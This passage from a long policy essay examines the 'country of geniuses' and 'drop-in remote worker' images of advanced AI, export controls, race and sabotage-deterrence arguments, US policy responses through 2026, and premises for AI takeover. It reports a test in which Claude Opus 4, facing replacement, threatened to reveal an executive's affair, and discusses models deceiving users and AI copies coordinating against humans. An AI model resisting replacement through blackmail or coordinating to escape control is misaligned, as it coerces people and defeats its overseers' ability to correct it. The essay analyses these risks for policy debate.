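3. A state that has it can pull ahead of others in science, technology and military power.
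4. Because AI can help to build better AI, even a temporary lead might become a lasting one.
5. Democracies should therefore get there first and keep advanced chips from their rivals.

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei is less confident about peace than about medicine, because a hostile government, unlike a disease, adapts its strategy to its opponents' plans, and both sides of a conflict can use AI. His best guess is an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies secures the supply of chips, scales up quickly and slows its adversaries down. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and share AI's benefits with countries that supported it. He compares this offer to Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American programme that shared civilian nuclear technology. Under the strategy, even the coalition's worst adversaries would eventually do better to accept the offer than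 to keep competing.

This argument assumes that the geniuses have no politics of their own and do research for whoever owns the data centre, as Aschenbrenner's worker does projects for an employer. When the interviewer Jordan Schneider asked on ChinaTalk how rapid AI progress would turn into national power, Amodei began with his definition of powerful AI. That definition covers only what the AI can do, so the reader has to assume that it will work for the state in question.

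Current Affairs, a left-wing American magazine, called Amodei's view of good democracies and bad autocracies shockingly simplistic, which is only partly fair. *The Adolescence of Technology* ranks those he fears might use AI to seize power: the Chinese Communist Party first, democracies that are competitive in AI second, undemocratic countries with large data centres third, and AI companies, by implication including his own, fourth. He wants to arm democracies "carefully and within limits". But the coalition still has to decide which governments count as democratic and what to do if a member stops being one, and he says less about this than about chips.

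### Why chips decide the question

This argument faced a test in January 2025, when the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek said that training the underlying model, V3, had cost about $6 million. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei argued that restricting China's supply of chips now mattered more, although R1's performance and V3's low reported cost had made the restrictions look pointless.

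Amodei estimated that the cost of training a model of a given ability falls about fourfold a year. He also judged DeepSeek's V3 to be about a factor of two behind the leading American models on the scaling curve. Ordinary progress would therefore have made V3 about eight times cheaper to train than American models developed a year earlier. A cost of $6 million would fit that trend if the earlier American model had cost $48 million, and Amodei put the cost of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at a few tens of millions. He concluded that DeepSeek had followed the existing trend. He expected companies to spend the savings on training better models, so the ones with the most chips would stay ahead.

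DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, which Amodei valued at about $1 billion. At that price, a million chips would cost $20 billion. He thought smugglers could hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion, let alone $100 billion. If China got millions of chips anyway, he foresaw a "bipolar" world in which the United States and China each had a country of geniuses, and China might pull ahead by putting more of its talent and money into military uses. If China didn't get them, he foresaw a "unipolar" world, at least for a time, in which only the United States and its allies had such models.

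His own fourfold trend makes that lead look short. If powerful AI takes a million chips in 2027, a company could train an equally capable model with about 250,000 chips in 2028 and 62,500 in 2029, not many more than DeepSeek reportedly had at the start of 2025. Running millions of copies would take many more chips, so China's "country of geniuses" would be smaller, but chip controls would only delay it. The lead would last only if AI helped the leader build better AI faster than the follower could catch up, which Amodei calls a possibility. His argument depends on much the same feedback loop as Aschenbrenner's.

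Other objections concern the controls themselves. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) suggested that they might be speeding up China's progress by pushing its engineers to use computing more efficiently. Amodei replied in his essay that DeepSeek had too many chips for scarcity to be the main cause of its innovations. On the forum LessWrong, the post *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls* objected that China and several other countries could steal the first such models. A reader answered that they probably wouldn't have enough computing power to compete. That is a good reply if the threat depends on running millions of geniuses, since a thief who copies the weights still needs the chips to run that many. It is much less reassuring if a few thousand copies are enough to do harm.

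### The adviser's five questions

Amodei's imagined national security adviser has to assess a country of 50 million geniuses that has just appeared. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei gives the adviser five things to worry about, and the country plays a different part in each:

| The adviser's question | The country's role | What else has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Is it hostile, and could it dominate the world militarily? | Hostile state | Its people have aims of their own |
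| Could terrorists use or manipulate some of its people? | Mercenaries | They follow almost anyone's instructions |
| Does a dictator or a rogue company control it, and could that owner dominate the world? | Another power's asset | They obey one owner |
| Could it cause mass unemployment or concentrate wealth just by taking part in the economy? | Trading partner | They are peaceful but far more productive than anyone else |
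| Could the rapid changes it brings be destabilising? | Source of upheaval | Their inventions spread faster than societies can adjust |

A country of perfectly obedient geniuses would not act as a hostile state, but it would be ideal for a terrorist or a dictator. Better control of AI therefore removes the adviser's worry about a hostile state and can add to the worries about terrorists and dictators. Amodei treats the country's own intentions as the key question about the hostile state, and answers that question separately.

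The number of AI geniuses also matters more for some threats than for others, since a terrorist would need only one of the 50 million. Amodei observes that people able to make a biological weapon have usually had long training and good careers, and rarely want to kill at random. If an AI guided ordinary people through each step, the ability would no longer be limited to people who are unlikely to use it. Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested that models might already be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas.

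The would-be attacker also needs materials, laboratory work and months of patience. The materials may not be much of an obstacle. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers of made-to-order DNA fulfilled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 flu virus. He thinks the best objection to his argument is that few disturbed people would choose this method or see it through, and he would bet that an attack won't happen as soon as it becomes widely possible. But he still expects a serious risk over several years and millions of users.

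A dictator would value AI workers' obedience as much as their intelligence. Autocrats need soldiers, police officers and censors, some of whom refuse to carry out the worst orders. Amodei argues that AI could remove this limit by taking over their work. It could fly swarms of armed drones, read a whole population's messages for signs of disloyalty and advise the ruler on strategy. This danger follows fairly directly from the idea of a drop-in remote worker, since any employer that replaces its staff with obedient software also loses the people who might have objected.

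Amodei thinks a competent official would probably call the new country the most serious national security threat in a century, "possibly ever". The official has to assume the country's population and abilities, and those assumptions are enough to justify the alarm. A real country of geniuses would also be less mysterious than the imagined one. Companies would build it over years, in data centres whose location and owners the official could look up, and several rival countries of this kind might exist at once. The thought experiment is useful for sorting the dangers, but it can't show how likely any of them is.

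### Tegmark's race without a winner

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who has worked on AI safety since 2017, objected to the coalition in the month Amodei proposed it. In *The Hopium Wars*, Tegmark (2024) argues that if the West races to build AGI, China almost certainly will too, and both will cut corners on safety. He calls this a "suicide race" rather than an arms race, because if either side finishes, it will have built something it can't control and both will lose. His main premise is that people are closer to building AGI than to learning how to control it. He points out that Amodei and Aschenbrenner accept that AI could escape human control, and differ from him mainly in predicting that it won't.

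Some invented values help to locate the disagreement. Suppose that two countries are equally likely to win the race. If the winner keeps control of its AI, it gains 20 and the loser loses 20. If it loses control, each country loses 100. If neither races, both get 0. With q as the chance that the race ends in loss of control, a country that races can expect:

(1 − q)(0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 20) − 100q = −100q

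Both countries would do better to call off the race, however small q is. But a country that thought it had an 80 per cent chance of winning would expect a payoff of 12(1 − q) − 100q, which is positive as long as q is below about 11 per cent. A government that is optimistic about its lead and its engineers can therefore have a reason to race even if it accepts that losing control would be a disaster.

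If one country stops alone, the other wins, and the country that stopped can expect −20(1 − q) − 100q, which is worse than −100q for any q below 1. Stopping alone helps a country only if it makes the rival slow down or take more care. With these values, Tegmark's argument is a strong case for an agreement between the two countries, but a much weaker case for one of them to stop alone.

Tegmark thinks the agreement could grow out of self-interest. He wants every country to allow "tool AI", meaning controllable AI that helps with specific goals, but to hold back AGI until its developers can give a quantitative guarantee that it is safe. He notes that regulators already require this of jet engines, whose chance of failure must be below 0.0001 per cent per hour. Once the United States and China had each adopted such rules to protect themselves, they could align them and press other countries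 to follow. According to Nextgov's *‘Team Human’ vs. AI* (2024), he also compared his proposed restrictions to those on human cloning and bioweapons.

The weak point is that Tegmark defines tool AI as controllable, so a regulator would still have to work out which agents qualify, and nobody yet knows how to calculate an agent's failure rate as engineers do for an engine. A government would also have to trust that its rival was following the rules. Amodei says he is sceptical of most international cooperation on AI, except possibly on biological weapons.

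A reader's comment below *The Hopium Wars* suggests that the two men may fear different things, one a loss of human control and the other permanent authoritarian rule. A dictator can use AI to rule forever only if the AI obeys him, so the more someone expects engineers to solve the control problem, the less they should worry about losing control and the more they should worry about a dictator.

### Deterrence by sabotage

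*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, tries to address both fears at once. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI. The paper argues that a country's rivals would not stand by while it built superintelligence, because it could dominate them if it succeeded, and they would suffer along with everyone else if it lost control. The rivals would therefore have reason to sabotage the project, at first through cyberattacks and in the last resort by bombing data centres. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

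The threat of sabotage is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner's government project, because an open attempt to win the race would give rivals a reason to attack it. Relying on that threat also requires less trust than Tegmark's agreement does, because China would not have to believe American promises about safety if it could disable American data centres.

But deterrence requires each side to know when the other has gone too far. A lab could make a decisive improvement in its algorithms without anyone outside noticing, whereas a nuclear test is hard to hide. If a decade of progress can happen in a year, the rival might have only months to notice, decide and act. It might also act on a false alarm, and an attack on another nuclear power's data centres could start a war. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose that states make clear in advance what they would respond to and how, and that they build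 data centres far from cities. Large data centres are at least easy to find, because they need enormous amounts of power. Deterrence is therefore more plausible if superintelligence depends on large data centres, as Amodei also assumes in his argument about chips, than if a small group with a better method could build it without them.

### Slow diffusion

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), doubt that AI would change the balance of power so suddenly. They expect AI to be as important as electricity or the internet, but to take decades to have its full effect. After a method is invented, companies have to make products from it, and people and institutions have to change how they work. Electricity did little for measured productivity until nearly forty years after the first central power station, because factory owners had to rearrange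 their buildings and production around it. Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous, which includes much of what armies do.

Their argument is a strong objection to assuming that a better model brings a decisive military advantage. A state can have the best AI and still take years to change its weapons, training and chain of command, while a rival with a slightly worse model adapts faster. The argument also answers the adviser's economic worries well, because those depend on how quickly firms hand work over to AI.

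The objection that companies need time to reorganise around AI is weaker against automated AI research. Aschenbrenner answers it directly with his "sonic boom", since a complete worker could join an organisation without much reorganisation. This is unproven for most companies, but AI labs have few of the usual obstacles. They build the model, employ the people who use it and can change their methods in a week. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that AI was already writing much of Anthropic's code and substantially speeding up work on its next models. A lab might still have to wait for experiments and chips, but it wouldn't have to wait for the rest of the economy to adopt its product.

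Some critics object to the whole style of argument. *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, from Perry World House, a global affairs centre at the University of Pennsylvania, compares predictions of a godlike machine in 2027 to religious prophecies of the end times. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* cites Amodei's "geniuses in a data center" as an example of the imagery AI companies use. These critics have a point, because both Aschenbrenner and Amodei let one event settle much of later history. But the resemblance to prophecy doesn't show which step in the argument is false. People can measure the speed of automated research and the number of chips, and those measurements should decide the matter.

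### Why a rival is easier to picture

Governments have long experience with rivals that have dangerous weapons. They know how to count an opponent's missiles, steal its plans, block its imports and threaten to retaliate. They can also guess at its motives. China's leaders, for example, want things that other leaders have wanted before. An AI that nobody controls has no capital city to threaten or ambassador to summon, and its aims might be unlike those of any government. Deterrence in particular requires an opponent that has something to lose and understands the threat.

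The two images make the familiar danger even easier to imagine. A worker has an employer, so people naturally ask who the employer is, and a country of geniuses in a data centre sounds like it belongs to the data centre's owner. In his essay on DeepSeek, Amodei discusses at length which states will have powerful AI but doesn't raise the possibility that none of them will control it. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important* summed up the choice he presented as one between an all-powerful AI owned by the United States and one owned by China. In both cases the AI has an owner, whom it presumably obeys.

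The evidence for the two threats also differs. Officials can estimate how many chips China has, while the evidence that an AI might resist control comes mostly from experiments and incidents that specialists interpret differently. These differences make the threat from a rival easier to explain to a minister and to connect with a policy that a ministry already knows how to carry out, but they don't make it more dangerous or more likely.

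A policy that reduces one danger can increase the other. Scaling up quickly helps a coalition stay ahead of China but leaves less time to find out whether the next model is safe. Export controls could help with both, because a leader whose rival is two years behind can use some of that lead to work on safety. The safety benefit depends on the leader slowing down, which a government that mainly fears China will be reluctant to allow.

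## What policymakers did with the images

American officials encountered the two images, or the forecasts behind them, in commission reports, letters and testimony from late 2024 onwards. The effect is easy to overrate, because members of Congress might not repeat a phrase they hear, believe the forecast behind a phrase they repeat, or vote differently because of a forecast they believe. When a government does act, it usually has other reasons as well.

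### A Manhattan Project for AGI

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a twelve-member body that advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. This was the first of 32 recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress*. Under the proposal, Congress would let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The defence secretary would give AI equipment a "DX" rating, which makes suppliers fill those orders before others.

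This proposal looks much like the government project that Aschenbrenner had predicted, and seemed to want, five months earlier. His essays had reached readers outside San Francisco, including Ivanka Trump, who shared them on social media. But people had compared AI with the atomic bomb long before 2024, so the resemblance is weak evidence that he influenced the proposal. Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, told Axios (2025) that he had suggested the idea to his colleagues, which traces it back to him but no further. Amodei's image is very unlikely to have played a part, because the report was current as of 11 October 2024, the month his essay appeared.

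The Commission's definition of its goal, AGI, fits neither image. It describes systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" that would also surpass the sharpest minds at every task. A competent remote worker in every field might meet the first standard. The second is higher than Amodei's standard for his geniuses, who outdo Nobel Prize winners only in most relevant fields. Because the definition combines these two standards, whoever ran the programme would not know which kind of system to build.

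In *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, Garrison Lovely (2024) noticed the same contradiction, along with several references to a "ChatGPT-3" that never existed. His more serious complaint was about the evidence for a claim by Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised the chief executive of the software company Palantir. Helberg said that "China is racing towards AGI", as Martina and Tong (2024) reported for Reuters. Lovely found only a handful of references to AGI in the 793-page report, all in passages recommending that the United States race to build it. He compared the claim to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union was ahead in nuclear missiles, although it turned out to have four intercontinental missiles while the United States had dozens.

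Lovely also cited a 2017 Chinese government plan, whose targets for the AI industry he read as ordinary industrial growth. A reader called Seth objected that the plan was poor evidence of what China's leaders privately wanted in 2024. He doubted that China was racing yet, but thought an American race might lead it to start. If Seth is right, the missing evidence matters even more, because the recommendation assumed a Chinese rival and could help create one.

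All twelve commissioners approved the report, but it also included advice on cheap imports and biotechnology, so the vote doesn't show that all twelve expected AGI soon. President Trump also invoked the Manhattan Project in November 2025, when he ordered a "Genesis Mission" and compared the two in urgency and ambition. But the mission's purpose is to apply AI to scientific research using government data and laboratories, and private companies still build the leading models.

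In *Questions Unasked and Unanswered*, the policy writer Dean Ball leaned against using the Manhattan Project or nuclear weapons as a guide to AGI. He acknowledged that the parallel Aschenbrenner had in mind, the enormous cost of the infrastructure, was a better one. Ball joined the White House science office in 2025 and helped draft the AI Action Plan, so at least one person writing policy there knew Aschenbrenner's argument and was unconvinced by part of it.

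### A new state in Paris

Amodei's phrase reached governments mainly through his own company, Anthropic. After the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, Anthropic published a statement in which he compared future AI systems to "an entirely new state populated by highly intelligent people" appearing "on the global stage", which made the image a matter for foreign ministries. He thought the comparison might be apt by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030.

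Amodei called the summit a missed opportunity. He wanted democracies to stay ahead and pay more attention to the supply of chips. He also wanted governments to enforce openness about AI companies' safety plans and track the effect on jobs, because a country of geniuses could bring the largest change to the labour market in human history. He raised the risk of losing control of AI, citing a report by nearly 100 experts and Anthropic's own evidence that models can deceive their users and pursue goals in unintended ways.

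Sixty-one countries and regional blocs signed the summit's final declaration, according to CSIS's *France’s AI Action Summit*. The United States and the United Kingdom refused. A British spokesperson said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance, a complaint similar to Amodei's. Vice-President JD Vance had taken nearly the opposite position in his speech to the summit. He said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, and that officials should ask who would benefit when a large incumbent asks for safety rules.

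### What Anthropic asked the White House for

A month later, the White House science office was collecting ideas for its AI Action Plan, and Anthropic (2025) submitted a ten-page response. Its definition of powerful AI, a list of four properties, differed from Amodei's. It required abilities "matching or exceeding" those of Nobel Prize winners, whereas Amodei had described geniuses who surpassed them. Anthropic compared the system's independence to that of a "highly capable employee" and left out the millions of copies and their speed.

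Anthropic's submission kept "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" as its summary but left out how large the workforce would be and how fast it would act. Those properties make the system comparable to a country and not just to one brilliant colleague. An official who read only the submission could not have worked out either one.

The requests were much more specific than the image:

- **Testing:** keep the government's AI Safety Institute, and give federal agencies the staff and classified computers to test any powerful model for national-security risks.
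- **Chips:** control sales to China of Nvidia's H20, and reduce the 1,700 H100 chips, worth about $40 million, that buyers in many countries could order without review.
- **Security:** open classified channels between AI laboratories and intelligence agencies, speed up security clearances, and write new standards for protecting data centres.
- **Energy:** build 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027, when Anthropic expected the training of a single leading model to need about five.
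- **Government use:** find every task in which federal employees process text, images, audio or video, and add AI to it.

Discussion of loss of control had almost disappeared since the Paris summit. The most directly relevant request was for a study of the security needed to keep "sufficient control" over highly agentic models. Saying so little about it may have been tactful, given Vance's speech.

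Most of the requests would also make sense to someone who thought the "country of geniuses" was thirty years away, because spies will try to steal any valuable software and ordinary data centres need electricity too. Granting every request would therefore not have shown that the government believed the forecast.

### What the administration did

The administration published the AI Action Plan in July 2025. Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* claims that many of the plan's recommendations reflect the company's submission, and praises the plan's support for faster permits, federal use of AI, safety testing and security. But Anthropic benefits from looking influential, the science office had received more than 10,000 comments, and other AI companies also wanted electricity and permits. The plan has its own image of AI as "an industrial revolution, an information revolution, and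 a renaissance" all at once.

A comparison of particular requests with later decisions is more informative:

| Anthropic's request in March 2025 | What the administration did in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Keep the AI Safety Institute and its testing agreements | Renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and kept the voluntary agreements |
| Control sales of the H20 to China | Required licences in April, then said in July that it would grant them |
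| Lower the 1,700-chip threshold | Repealed the whole rule that contained it |
| Speed up permits and add 50 gigawatts | Made faster permits a priority of the Action Plan |
| Use AI throughout the government | Made faster federal adoption a priority of the plan |

Anthropic had the most success with requests that would help the whole industry grow. It had the least success on chips, which Nvidia wanted to keep selling, even though government action there mattered most to Amodei's argument about rival countries of geniuses.

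Anthropic tried again in December 2025, when its head of national security told a Senate subcommittee that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the most important factor the United States could control (Chhabra, 2025, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*). Chhabra said the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as China's best, and their output was perhaps a hundred times China's. He urged the administration not to allow exports of chips such as Nvidia's H200. Six days later Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China.

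Neither image led to the controls that survived. Chhabra recounts that the first Trump administration restricted exports of chip-making equipment, and that the broad controls on AI chips date from October 2022, well before Aschenbrenner or Amodei published the images.

### Three mentions in Congress

Jack Clark, another co-founder of Anthropic, used the phrase in testimony to the House committee on competition with China on 25 June 2025. *Testimony of Jack Clark* (Clark, 2025) calls the country of geniuses "a useful conceptual framework" for powerful AI. The image appears three times in the transcript of the hearing, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025). Clark used it twice. Mark Beall, who had helped to launch the Pentagon's AI centre, used it once, imagining the geniuses inventing missiles and missile defences. No member of Congress repeated it, and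 nobody mentioned a drop-in remote worker.

Committee members also used their own images. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, played a clip from *The Matrix* and called the film's rogue army a form of AGI. Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, wanted the country to pursue AI with the urgency of the Manhattan Project. Clark replied that the comparison was partly wrong because private companies had developed the most advanced AI. Members' questions about jobs concerned unemployed graduates and industrial towns in Ohio.

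Two members raised ideas close to the forecasts without using either phrase. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, understood that AI systems would soon be able to do their own research and development, and asked where the red line was. Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether any state that lost control of its AI, including the United States, might create an independent "actor" that the whole world would have to deal with, an idea very close to Amodei's hostile country. Zvi's *Congress Asks Better Questions* quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who called the hearing the most serious discussion of AGI that Congress had ever held.

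Clark gave the committee an example of misalignment. In a test, Claude Opus 4 worked as an assistant at a fictional company and read emails implying that it would soon be replaced and that the executive in charge was having an affair. In some scenarios it threatened to reveal the affair. Clark said that the situation was extreme, that Anthropic had not seen such behaviour in the real world, and that models from every major lab behaved similarly in tests. He concluded that "we can manage it at home, but can't manage it in China".

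The test doesn't support that conclusion. It showed an American company's model misbehaving, and he presented no comparable evidence about how well American companies could prevent it. But he used this finding about misalignment as another argument for export controls, which the committee already favoured. When Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked whether he should worry, Clark said no, because AI companies do this research and publish it, but Dunn was not sure he felt "a lot better".

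Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, asked whether third-party checks should be mandatory for high-risk uses of AI. Clark thought it was too early and that the government and companies should first agree on the tests, ideally within a year. By his own forecast, powerful AI could have arrived only months after that.

Soon after the hearing, on 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws from a larger bill. Clark had wanted states to remain free to pass such laws unless there was a federal framework. Anthropic, state governments and child-safety campaigners all wanted the ban removed, and the majority was so large that it is impossible to tell whose argument mattered.

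### How the date became firmer

Anthropic's forecasts in these months sound alike, but they differ in how much they promise:

| Occasion in 2025 | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Amodei's Paris statement, February | Possibly by 2026 or 2027, almost certainly by 2030 |
| Submission to the White House, March | Could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027 |
| Anthropic's web summary of the submission | Expected in late 2026 or early 2027 |
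| Clark's written testimony, June | Could be buildable by late 2026 or early 2027 |
| Clark's answer to a question at the hearing | Expected at the end of 2026 |

Anthropic wrote "we expect" in its web summary, which is firmer than the document it summarises. At the hearing, Clark gave a cautious forecast in his prepared statement and a confident one when Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, questioned him. Something "buildable" by a date may take another two years to build, so a listener could reasonably have come away with either forecast.

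As of December 2026, there is no clear evidence of a system that meets Amodei's definition. If none exists, Clark's spoken forecast was wrong, but the Paris statement could still prove right in the next four years. An official who heard only Clark's more confident version might conclude that the warning was exaggerated, although a delay of a few years would hardly change the case for preparing.

### The charge of self-interest

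Vance had spoken about incumbents in general, but in October 2025 David Sacks, who advised the White House on AI, wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means a company shapes the rules to suit itself, for example by supporting requirements that smaller competitors can't afford. Sacks was responding to an essay in which Clark had called AI "a real and mysterious creature", not to the image of the remote worker or the country of geniuses. In August he had rejected the forecast itself, arguing that the leading models were staying close together in capability, whereas the "doomers" had expected one to improve itself and leave the rest behind.

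Anthropic's submission gives the charge some support. A government that added AI to every suitable federal task would be an enormous customer, and Anthropic already sold versions of Claude for national-security work. Export controls also hold back its Chinese competitors. The evidence for regulatory capture is weaker. Clark passed up an obvious opportunity to endorse mandatory testing when Khanna suggested it, and in its submission Anthropic wanted the government to gather evidence before it required anything.

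Sacks's point that models are staying close in performance is the more useful objection, because anyone can check it against released models. It counts against one company or country gaining a runaway lead, but several "countries of geniuses" could still arrive at about the same time.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei complained that many US policymakers seemed to see nothing to worry about, and that some denied AI posed any risks. His account may be too gloomy, since these were the people he was trying to persuade. Still, it suggests that his "country of geniuses" image had not persuaded many officials, even after they had heard it from his company for nearly a year.

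### The official word becomes "superintelligence"

The mood changed in the second half of 2026, after AI agents broke into real organisations during tests. On 12 September Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier". As ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026), he proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic immediately committed to having the evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

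Trump first responded that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Later that month, after his summit with Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September that it had agreed with China on a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Beijing's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to the Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

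Four days later Trump and six technology executives, including Amodei, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. In October Trump named Jay Clayton to lead a "Super Intelligence Force".

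The official term in late 2026 is "superintelligence", and the administration has not named anything after the remote worker or the country of geniuses. The word appears in the later steps of Aschenbrenner's argument, but Beall and several members of Congress were already using it at the June 2025 hearing. Beall proposed there a narrow dialogue with China on superintelligence if uncontrollable systems seemed imminent, while vigorous competition continued. The September 2026 agreement is closer to his proposal than to Amodei's coalition of democracies.

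The accord's external auditor resembles the outside evaluators Amodei had asked for seventeen days earlier. This is stronger evidence of his influence than anything in the Action Plan, because the proposal was specific, the accord came soon after it, and he signed the accord. But he made the proposal in an essay about slowing down, and by then officials also had real incidents to respond to, so the "country of geniuses" image may have played no part.

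### Influence and guesswork

The documents show that Anthropic used the phrase "country of geniuses" with the White House and Congress, and that Beall adopted it. They also show that some members of Congress took automated AI research and loss of control seriously, but not that the phrase persuaded anyone. Members who had read the news, seen *The Matrix* or heard Clark's account of blackmail could have formed the same worry without it.

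Survey experiments could isolate the effect of wording by showing randomly chosen groups different descriptions of the same system. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three similar experiments with news headlines and 10,800 participants. Headlines about catastrophe increased people's concern about catastrophic risks without reducing their concern about AI's existing harms. This suggests framing can change which dangers the public thinks about. But the experiments did not test "remote worker" or "country of geniuses", and the participants were not officials, who also have to consider lobbyists and voters.

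A proper test of these phrases would describe AI with the same abilities, number of copies and date to three groups, and change only the comparison. One group would read about remote workers, another about a country, and the third would read a plain description with no comparison. If the country group worried more about China and the worker group more about jobs, that would support the suspicion that each image steers people towards a familiar problem. It would also be useful to ask each group who would control the AI, since neither phrase specifies this.

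The best evidence of what influenced a particular decision would be drafts, emails and interviews with the people who made it. Kuiken's account, for example, identifies who proposed the Manhattan Project recommendation, so somebody could ask him whether he had read Aschenbrenner. Without an answer, Aschenbrenner's influence on the Commission is a reasonable guess. There is less reason to think that Amodei's phrase changed policy on chips, because the administration heard his company's case repeatedly and then allowed the sales.

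## What the images do and do not imply about loss of control

To conclude that AI systems will take control away from humans, someone has to accept six premises:

1. The systems are skilled enough to outdo the people who would resist them.
2. They are numerous and fast enough to affect a whole society.
3. They can act in the world, through computers, machines or other people.
4. They can coordinate with one another.
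5. They are disposed to act against human wishes.
6. Nobody detects and stops them in time.

The remote worker and the country of geniuses are both descriptions of ability, so they bear mainly on skill, numbers, access and coordination:

| Premise | Drop-in remote worker | Country of geniuses |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | That of a competent employee | Above a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields |
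| Numbers and speed | One hire; the 100 million come from Aschenbrenner's next chapter | Millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed |
| Access | The company's accounts, software and staff | Everything open to a person working virtually, plus robots and laboratory equipment |
| Coordination | Works with human colleagues | Copies can work together on one task |
| Disposition | Open | Open |
| Detection | Open, though an employee usually has a manager | Open, though high speed leaves people less time |

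Access and coordination are less certain than the table suggests. An employer decides what its worker's account can do, and a payroll agent that could prepare payments but not release them would still do most of the clerk's job. Aschenbrenner expects competition to weaken such limits. He thinks AI will be part of many critical systems within a few years, including military ones, because adversaries would dominate any country that held back. Amodei defines coordination as copies collaborating on a task somebody has given them. To collaborate against that person, they would also have to recognise a common aim and hide it from her.

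Suppose, though, that skill, numbers, access and coordination are all certain. The chance of a takeover is then

P = d × u

where d is the chance that the systems are disposed to attempt one, and u is the chance that nobody stops them if they do. Someone who puts d and u at 5 per cent each gets one in 400. Someone who puts both at 95 per cent gets about 90 per cent. These two people could agree on every word of Amodei's definition.

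### An argument from numbers

Two years before Aschenbrenner and Amodei published their images, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AI could defeat humanity without being smarter than people. The AI he describes can do anything a person working remotely from a computer could do, so it is effectively a drop-in remote worker, though he doesn't call it that.

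Karnofsky assumes human-level AI arrives around 2036 and takes far more computing power to train than to run as a single copy. Whoever trained it could then use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces and 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers and research how to run more copies on each computer. Karnofsky asks readers to imagine an equally large population of skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. He thinks this would alarm anyone, and that the same number of AIs without bodies should be alarming too.

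Karnofsky asks readers to suppose that "for some weird reason" people keep designing AI systems that coordinate to overthrow humanity, and he explicitly leaves the systems' motive for later essays. He therefore argues only that such systems could win if they attacked. He believes this is enough to justify worry, because very few things could end civilisation even if they tried, and he thinks anyone who plans to build such a thing should have to explain why it wouldn't be dangerous.

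Karnofsky's demand for precautions is a sensible rule for builders, but it doesn't give an estimate of the danger. Most national armies could overthrow their governments, yet very few do in any given year, so we can't infer much from the ability to seize power about how often anyone will use it. Countries that no longer fear military coups achieved this through laws, training and divided commands, which supports taking precautions.

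His numbers look high for the next few years. Epoch AI's upper estimate for the end of 2027, 171 million agents on frontier models, is only about 2 per cent of the number of people alive. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, introduces an interview with Karnofsky by describing a world with tens or hundreds of billions of human-level machines. Running even 10 billion would take nearly 60 times the capacity behind Epoch AI's upper estimate. Capacity would grow that much in under three years at the recent rate of 4.6-fold a year, but nobody knows whether that rate can last.

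The number of copies may matter less than Karnofsky suggests. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum by a self-described non-specialist, finds a takeover plausible but doubts that it depends on so many. This seems right, since a few thousand copies with access to weapons or banking systems could do more harm than 100 million processing invoices. If so, a low estimate of the number of copies is only modestly reassuring, and what the copies are disposed to do matters much more.

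### Aschenbrenner on the first workers and their successors

Aschenbrenner discusses disposition in his chapter on "superalignment", the control of AI much smarter than people, which he worked on at OpenAI. He thinks misaligned superintelligence is probably not the biggest risk from AI and worries more about new weapons, destructive wars and authoritarian rule. He has also argued against pausing AI development.

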